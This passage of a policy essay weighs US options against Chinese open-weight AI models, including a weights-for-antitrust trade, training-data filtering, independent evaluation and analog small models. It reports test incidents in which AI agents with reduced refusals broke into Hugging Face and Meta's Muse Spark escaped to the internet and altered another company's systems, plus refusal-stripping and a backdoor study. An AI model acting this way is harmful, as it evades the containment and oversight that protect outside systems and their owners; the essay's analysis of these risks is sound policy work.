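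According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke*, the attacking agents ran on closed OpenAI models during an internal test, with the models' refusals to help with hacking reduced. This supports the letter's claim that closed models aren't safe by default. But OpenAI could shut its agents down, and nobody could shut down the same model if a criminal were running it at home.

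### Can a lab leave the dangerous abilities out?

If a lab could remove a model's dangerous abilities and keep the useful ones, the model could be both strong and safe enough to publish. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests leaves the knowledge behind them in the model, where a criminal could unlock it. A lab can go further by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it.

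Removing documents from training data is most promising for biology, because much of what someone would need to make a weapon consists of specific laboratory findings, such as materials, conditions and results, which a model learns from particular documents and can't easily work out by reasoning. Thinking Machines points to two 2025 studies, including *Deep Ignorance* by O'Brien and colleagues, in which removing documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons lowered the models' scores on tests of harmful ability and left unrelated abilities intact.

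Thinking Machines still calls this an open research question. A model that reasons well might work out some of what the filter removed, and dangerous papers are hard to separate from ordinary ones. A criminal could also train the missing papers back in or let the model look them up online. Filtering makes misuse harder, especially for people who don't know which papers to look for, but a well-funded group of biologists could probably get around it.

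Moonshot tried something similar with hacking and had much less success. It removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which cut the model's score on the hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so about five-sixths of the improvement survived. The score doesn't show which skills Moonshot removed, and they may have included some of the most dangerous ones, but the model it published was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

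One would expect this if hacking is mostly good programming. Britain's AI Security Institute sees hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and in working independently, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A model that can find a bug in order to fix it can also find one to exploit. A lab that filtered hard enough to remove the skill would probably also damage the coding ability that makes people choose Kimi or Claude.

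Filtering could therefore make a model for hospitals or law firms considerably safer with little loss of capability. It would help least with coding agents, where American labs most need a strong model to compete.

### What a release in May 2027 might contain

OpenAI began selling GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If it had to publish the weights after six months, anyone could download them in mid-May 2027. Nobody has proposed that OpenAI do this, but the model is an example of what an evaluator might have to approve under the trade.

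On December 1 the AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network that the institute hardened without deliberately planting a way in. Both models broke into it unaided in every run they completed, doing original security research along the way. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

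The testers made the attack easier in some ways. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The testers had also switched off the models' safeguards. For a closed model, the results are a worst case that few customers could reach, but anyone who removed the refusals from a model with published weights would have the same capabilities.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, another outside test, found a similar jump on real software and hardware. It compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on finding and exploiting unknown flaws. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, Elite, so GPT-6 Astra was still far from being able to break into every system.

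The AI Security Institute considers its result consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. If the evaluator treated that level as an absolute limit, it would have to refuse to let the weights be published in May. If it used marginal risk, its decision would depend on what Chinese labs had published by then. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, so an open-weight model might be about as capable by May, though that lag may not hold after a jump this large.

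If no Chinese lab had caught up, GPT-6.2 Astra would meet the memo's goal of an American model that beats every Chinese alternative, but it would fail both tests. OpenAI would have to offer a weaker or smaller model instead. The weights would be much easier to approve after Chinese labs had caught up, but by then releasing them would do less to win developers back.

### Who could evaluate the models

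CAISI is the most obvious choice. It has already tested models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, and it works with its British counterpart. The White House's voluntary review would be a poor substitute. A mix of officials runs it, rather than a single agency, and they have not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

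The review's exemption for open-weight models would also have to end, at least for labs in the trade. MacCarthy uses Meta to show how odd the exemption is. During a security test, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. MacCarthy sees no reason why version 1.2 should escape the same scrutiny just because Meta plans to publish its weights. The opinion piece in the Washington Examiner defends the exemption, arguing that the recent incidents don't justify making every downloadable model wait for federal review. That is a fair objection to a general rule, but the trade would add only a few reviews a year, all for companies that had asked for a legal benefit.

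Even a few reviews would require staff that CAISI may not have. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework in which CAISI would have to test frontier models before release but could not block them, and developers could go ahead if it missed the deadline. The requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. A missed deadline would be worse for published weights than for a service, because the lab couldn't withdraw the weights if CAISI found a problem a week later. Under the trade, a missed deadline should therefore postpone the release, but the lab should keep its antitrust protection if the evaluator caused the delay.

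Private evaluators could share the work. OpenAI (2026) asked METR and Redwood Research to assess how its models had behaved in the Hugging Face break-in. In October, *An update on independent evaluators* announced that Anthropic had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. However, the labs chose these evaluators themselves, and the trade should not allow that.

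When a lab plans to publish weights, an evaluator also needs to be able to train the model further, because future users will. Thinking Machines made versions of Inkling that complied with harmful requests and tested them for help with hacking and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These versions were no more dangerous than existing open-weight models. Four outside organizations also tested Inkling before its release: Scale AI, Handshake AI, FAR.AI and Apollo Research. But Thinking Machines ran the retraining study itself, and an independent evaluator would most need to repeat that study.

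### What the tests miss

Current tests exaggerate some dangers. The UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks have no active defenders or defensive software, and a model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. A real bank's security team might notice an attack and stop it halfway.

Pre-release evaluations can also understate the danger, because people will spend years retraining the model, connecting it to new tools and running it on cheaper machines. A closed lab can retest its model and add restrictions as these techniques improve. The evaluator of an open model has to leave a margin for techniques that don't exist yet, and nobody knows how large that margin should be.

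Testers can measure a model's knowledge of biology more easily than whether its advice would work. MacCarthy recounts that Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, told a Chinese open-weight model with its guardrails removed that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus. The model's answer showed that the refusals were gone, but it could still have contained mistakes that would make the attempt fail, and checking it in a laboratory would be dangerous.

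Testing models' hacking skills has already caused harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an OpenAI evaluation, and Muse Spark reached the internet because Irregular, the outside testing company, made a configuration error. An evaluator that deliberately removed a frontier model's refusals would need much better isolation than these tests had.

### Publishing in stages

Thinking Machines proposes widening access gradually and gathering evidence at each step. A developer might first give trusted defenders access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, so they could repair their systems before the public got the model. It could then open a monitored service to everyone and let customers fine-tune the model on its servers, where it could still watch for misuse and cut people off. Vetted researchers might examine the weights before anyone could download them.

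Each step would depend on what the developer had learned, and it might never take the last one. A model that is too dangerous to publish today might become safe enough later, once defenders had adapted. Thinking Machines sells fine-tuning on its own servers, so it has a commercial interest in one of these steps. It also admits it hasn't worked out what evidence should be enough to move from one step to the next. Özcan and colleagues likewise want openness to depend on demonstrated safety. They found no common standard for deciding, so one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

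The trade would already include some of these steps, because a lab would sell each model as a service for several months before publishing it. In those months, the lab's records would show how people tried to misuse the model, and software companies could use the model to find and repair flaws. An evaluator that could read those records would know far more than one that only tested the model in a laboratory. These benefits are a good safety reason to delay release, separate from the lab's wish to earn money first.

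But developers can't plan around a release that depends on evidence nobody has yet. Congress could set the date of the evaluator's decision and require the lab to have its substitute, a weaker or more heavily filtered model, ready by then. Developers would know when the next American model was coming, but they would have to wait for the decision to learn how good it would be.

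## How the trade compares with other responses

The Manhattan Institute's memo calls its proposed settlement "far better than the alternatives" for keeping the United States at the frontier and preventing China from dominating open-weight AI. The table compares the trade with six alternatives on four questions.

| Response | More American open models? | Less reliance on Chinese ones? | Fewer dangerous releases? | Effect on competition |
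|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trade | Yes, if labs accept it | Some, if the models are recent, or small and cheap | Only from labs that join | Helps below the frontier; joint delays hurt at the frontier |
| Ban on Chinese models | Perhaps, by creating demand | A lot in the US, none abroad | No | Hurts |
| Limits on government use | A few, by creating demand | In government and utilities | No | Hurts slightly |
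| Voluntary releases | Some | Slowly | No | Helps |
| Public funding | Yes | Probably, if a few labs get most of it | Yes, for the funded models | Helps |
| Chip controls and fraud enforcement | No | Some, over time | Delays some Chinese ones | Little effect in the US |
| Mandatory small models | Yes, but only small ones | Some, at small sizes | No, but adds little danger | Helps slightly |

### Banning or restricting Chinese models

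In the weeks after Kimi K3 came out, senior officials debated sanctions, a trade blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies' dealings with Chinese labs. The administration backed off for the time being when Silicon Valley objected, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which cites the New York Times. As of mid-October it had not blacklisted any Chinese lab over distillation, according to Zhou (2026), *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. In a similar effort in 2025, the White House considered letting companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials also dropped that idea and others because some of them feared slowing American innovation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese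 AI models*.

A ban on Chinese models would probably reduce American companies' use of them faster than any other response. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of the tokens Americans requested through OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. If those customers had to switch, models such as Amazon's Ergo would gain many users at once, and more American companies might find it worthwhile to build open models. A ban would also reduce the danger of Chinese backdoors, which no test can rule out.

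But existing legal tools are poorly suited to restricting Chinese open-weight models. The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts what Americans may send to a listed company, and a programmer who downloads Kimi from Hugging Face sends Moonshot nothing. Hugging Face's staff could still use Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in July, even though Zhipu was already on the list. The president could instead declare an emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and restrict transactions with Chinese labs. But that law exempts "information or informational materials", and in 2020 two federal judges relied on that exemption to block restrictions on TikTok. A court would have to decide whether a model's weights qualify.

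Just Security considers it an abuse to use national security law to protect one company's intellectual property. It would instead have the company go to the International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe American intellectual property rights. That probably wouldn't work for downloads, because a federal appeals court held in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that the commission's authority covers physical goods, not digital files sent from abroad.

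A ban would be hard to enforce even with clear legal authority. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how it would apply to a Chinese model that an American company runs on its own servers, or one that an American startup has improved and a European company hosts. Cloud companies would be the easiest to police, but OpenAI's Dean Ball warned that scaring them off would "drive startups to sketchier providers", according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*.

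Honest businesses would also pay more under a ban. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) compares a ban to the tariffs that keep Chinese electric cars out of the United States. It says Americans got higher prices and less choice, while Chinese carmakers came to dominate other countries' markets faster. A ban would also keep out models less effectively than the tariffs keep out cars, because people can download models, and criminals would ignore the ban altogether.

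The administration may get part of the effect of a ban without imposing one. A source told Axios that the real policy was "slower and more durable", relying on procurement rules, threats of sanctions and public pressure. Cursor, the coding tool, has told Congress that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. This could mean that pressure works, but Cursor has another reason to switch, because SpaceX, which bought it in August, develops the competing Grok models.

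### Keeping Chinese models out of government work

A November 20 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) proposes a narrower response. The committees' two Republican chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They would also forbid buying Chinese models with federal cybersecurity grants, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. An order made public in October already keeps DeepSeek out of federal civilian agencies.

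The chairmen argue mainly from the precedent of Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecom equipment makers. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that their equipment threatened American networks, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion program to replace it. The chairmen think AI models will be harder to remove because anyone can adapt one, rename it and build it into another product.

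The government has good reason to act before a market settles, and it can choose its own suppliers without telling private companies which models to run. But the comparison with Huawei exaggerates how hard it is to switch models. The chairmen write that replacing a model can take months, which is much less time than it takes to replace equipment on thousands of cell towers. Developers also abandoned European models within about two years.

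The evidence supports the order against DeepSeek better than it supports a rule against every Chinese lab. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were easy to hijack, while GLM-5.2 resisted every public attack the testers tried. A general rule makes more sense as a precaution against backdoors.

Contractors would have trouble complying. A programmer who used Cursor to write software for a federal agency could break the rule without knowing it, because Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Technical checks wouldn't help much, because hashing a model's files can identify only an exact copy of Kimi, and changing a single weight changes the hash. The agency would have to rely on suppliers to disclose what they had built on.

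The rule would not restrict most private use, so it would harm competition less than a ban would, but it would also reduce reliance less. It would increase the supply of American models only if the government bought enough of them to make up for their higher prices. Uren reports that the committees want federal purchases to provide "anchor demand" for American open-weight models.

### Leaving releases voluntary

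Congress could also do nothing new. American companies are already publishing weights, and the best American open-weight model was only about three months behind the best Chinese one in early December. The same week, Nvidia announced its Nemotron 4 family, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps*.

Brookings thinks new policies that impede America's own open-weight developers would be the greatest threat to the country's leadership in AI. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gives an example of a restriction that backfired. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and both models were down worldwide for 18 days. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown began, and its founder publicly lamented the sudden restriction of frontier models.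 R Street concludes that foreign developers will not commit to technology that Washington can turn off. This also supports the trade, because no government can turn off weights that a developer has already downloaded.

Voluntary releases come mostly from companies such as Amazon and Nvidia, which don't depend on selling access to their models. Brookings concedes that investors have put far less money into companies specializing in open weights than into OpenAI and Anthropic, though it points out that companies have built profitable businesses on open systems such as Linux and Android. A voluntary system will therefore probably keep producing useful American models, but not the frontier labs' best older models. Companies can also stop releasing open models, as Meta did with Llama.

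Voluntary release also leaves each developer to judge its own model's dangers. R Street proposes voluntary federal guidelines and better ways to check models, and it doubts that restricting individual models works. After Anthropic limited Mythos to selected defenders, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results on the same software by coordinating several older open-weight models. That is good evidence that some hacking ability spreads despite restrictions. But the firms knew this software had flaws, which makes finding them easier, and the result isn't evidence about biological weapons.

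### Paying for open models

The government could pay other developers to build open models instead of persuading frontier labs to publish theirs. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, proposed in 2025 that the United States maintain several labs, each with at least 10,000 leading AI chips. It counted roughly 20 American labs already releasing good models and about as many in China, but many of the American labs published smaller models under stricter licenses. The campaign warned against dividing the money among many small projects, because none would have enough computing power to train a leading model.

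The ATOM Project gives no price, but if a chip costs $3 an hour, running 10,000 of them all year would cost about $263 million, and four such clusters would cost about $1.05 billion. The real figure is probably higher, because this rough estimate leaves out salaries and data, and the largest models have grown since 2025. It is still small compared with the $5 billion that Congress set aside to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment.

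Existing federal support is much smaller. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) encourages open-weight AI, and in August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million for the Allen Institute for AI to build fully open models for science. At $3 per chip per hour, that sum would rent a 10,000-chip cluster for about seven months. A bill advancing in Congress in September 2026 would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

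Unlike the trade, public funding doesn't depend on OpenAI or Anthropic agreeing to anything, and it lets the government set the terms. The government could require an Apache 2.0 license, an independent evaluation, and publication of the training data as well as the weights. James Landay of Stanford HAI argues that only a fully open model lets people decide whether to trust it and how to improve it. He thinks American and Chinese labs are far from offering one. Open training data would also give a buyer in India or Brazil a way to examine an American model, which the trade would not do.

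The main doubt is whether money would be enough. Amazon can afford far more computing than a federal program is likely to buy, yet its model Ergo still performed worse than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Congress could also cut the funding after a year or two, and officials might choose the wrong labs.

The House committees propose a national initiative that might help with quality. It would give American developers "lawful access to American frontier models for training", as well as public computing power. Thinking Machines, for example, could then legally collect Claude's answers to improve Inkling. Uren likes the idea and expects OpenAI's and Anthropic's lobbyists to hate it.

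The labs would lose some of their advantage but keep their weights private. Chinese developers could download and learn from the improved Inkling, but they would get only what Inkling had learned. That seems better for the labs than publishing Claude itself, particularly if the American developers pay for access.

### Chip controls and enforcement against distillation

China's open-weight lead depends partly on American technology, so Washington could try to slow Chinese labs. In April 2026 the House Select Committee on China found that China was still lawfully buying large volumes of advanced AI chips and smuggling in others. The committee supports the MATCH Act, which would tighten controls on the technology and have the State and Commerce departments first ask allies to adopt matching controls. Mint reported that the Commerce Department announced an interim rule in November to stop Chinese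 companies from using AI chips remotely. Lau and colleagues describe a push in Congress for stricter controls in the annual defense bill.

Chip controls would make the trade easier to carry out. The Institute for Progress estimated that American labs' 16-fold advantage in computing power should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so if each doubling matters equally, each is worth a little over three months. If tighter controls halved Chinese labs' computing power, a six-month gap might therefore grow to about nine months. American labs that published a model every three months could then wait six months after each model's first sale, instead of three, and stay ahead throughout.

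Export controls would not create any American open models, though, and a shortage of chips could make Chinese labs more likely to publish their models and let other companies run them for users. They also don't affect models already online. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that the controls still work, but only when applied at the right chokepoints.

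Enforcement against distillation is a more precise response than the trade. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) proposes sanctioning labs for industrial-scale fraud, such as using fake accounts, but not for distillation itself. He thinks a ban on distillation would be unenforceable because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. A ban would also protect two or three frontier labs while hurting every other developer. He thinks Washington already has the legal powers it needs.

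Sanctioning Chinese labs for the attacks would punish the clearest wrongdoing without restricting users of Chinese models. But Fedasiuk expects that stopping the attacks would slow Chinese progress but not halt it, because Chinese labs also do original research. A sanction on a lab might also deter American companies from using its existing models, even those built without fraud. Axios reports that advocates of open models worry about this kind of indirect ban.

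### Requiring small models without a bargain

Congress could also order frontier labs to publish small versions of their models. *Position*, the 2025 paper on "analog" models, would require a lab to publish one within one to three months of releasing a frontier model. The small model would have 0.5% to 5% of the original's parameters and a similar design. The lab would train it on the same data, refine it by distillation from the large model, and publish it under a permissive license.

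The paper's purpose is safety research. It cites an experiment in which researchers planted a backdoor in several models and found a way to suppress it in one with half a billion parameters. They transferred the fix to larger models, where the backdoor's success rate fell from nearly 100% to under 5%. If this worked at every scale, outside researchers could find flaws in GPT or Claude without having the weights. But the fixes the paper describes were transferred between models that differed in size by at most a factor of eight, while an analog would be 20 to 200 times smaller than its original.

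Analogs might also be more useful to businesses than they are meant to be. The analog of a trillion-parameter model would have 5 billion to 50 billion parameters, a range that includes many of the models developers download most. The paper describes analogs as too weak to replace the large model commercially, but it also cites research in which compression reduced a large model's ability by less than 2%. Analogs that kept nearly that much ability would be serious competitors to Qwen, and labs would fight the requirement much harder. Analogs that were much weaker would probably do little to reduce reliance on China.

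The paper estimates that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, which is probably too low. It budgets 5,700 hours on one chip for the initial training, which by a rough calculation is enough for about 170 billion tokens of text, while frontier models are trained on many trillions. Training the analog on the same data as the frontier model, as the paper proposes, would cost millions of dollars, though a frontier lab could easily afford that.

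Forcing labs to publish their weights raises a harder problem. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may have to pay a company whose secrets it discloses. But the company has no such claim if it knowingly gave up secrecy in exchange for a valuable government benefit. A lab ordered to publish its weights could therefore argue that the government had taken its property, while a lab that published them in return for an antitrust safe harbor would have a much weaker case. The trade is legally safer because it is voluntary, but this also means that labs can turn it down and publish nothing.

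### Combining the alternatives with the trade

Chip controls and fraud enforcement would combine best with the trade, because they would let American labs wait longer before publishing their models. Federal purchases would also help. If agencies bought access to the published models from American hosts, more hosts would offer them, and the labs could earn money by supporting them. Congress could include federal contracts in the trade, since OpenAI says it doesn't need the antitrust protection.

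The analog proposal could make the release duty less demanding. A lab that refused to publish last year's flagship might agree to publish a small model distilled from this year's. That release would expose fewer secrets and, with independent evaluation, should be easier to approve. The model would still help with the everyday tasks companies use small Qwen models for.

A ban on Chinese models would work against the trade, even though both are meant to promote American ones. The labs would no longer have to match Kimi's quality or DeepSeek's price to win American customers, so they could meet their duty with mediocre models. Users abroad would keep choosing Chinese models.

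Voluntary releases could make the trade unnecessary without any decision by Congress. If Amazon and Nvidia keep publishing models as competitive as Ergo, year-old models from the frontier labs will add little. But a release duty would still have some value because those companies might stop.

Public funding combined with lawful access to frontier models would be the most complete substitute for the trade. The funding would pay for open models directly, and guidance from the antitrust agencies would let the labs share most security warnings. Congress would then not need to permit joint delays, the part of the trade that could harm competition most. However, the government would have to pay for the models openly, whereas under the trade the labs would pay for them and their delays might harm customers.
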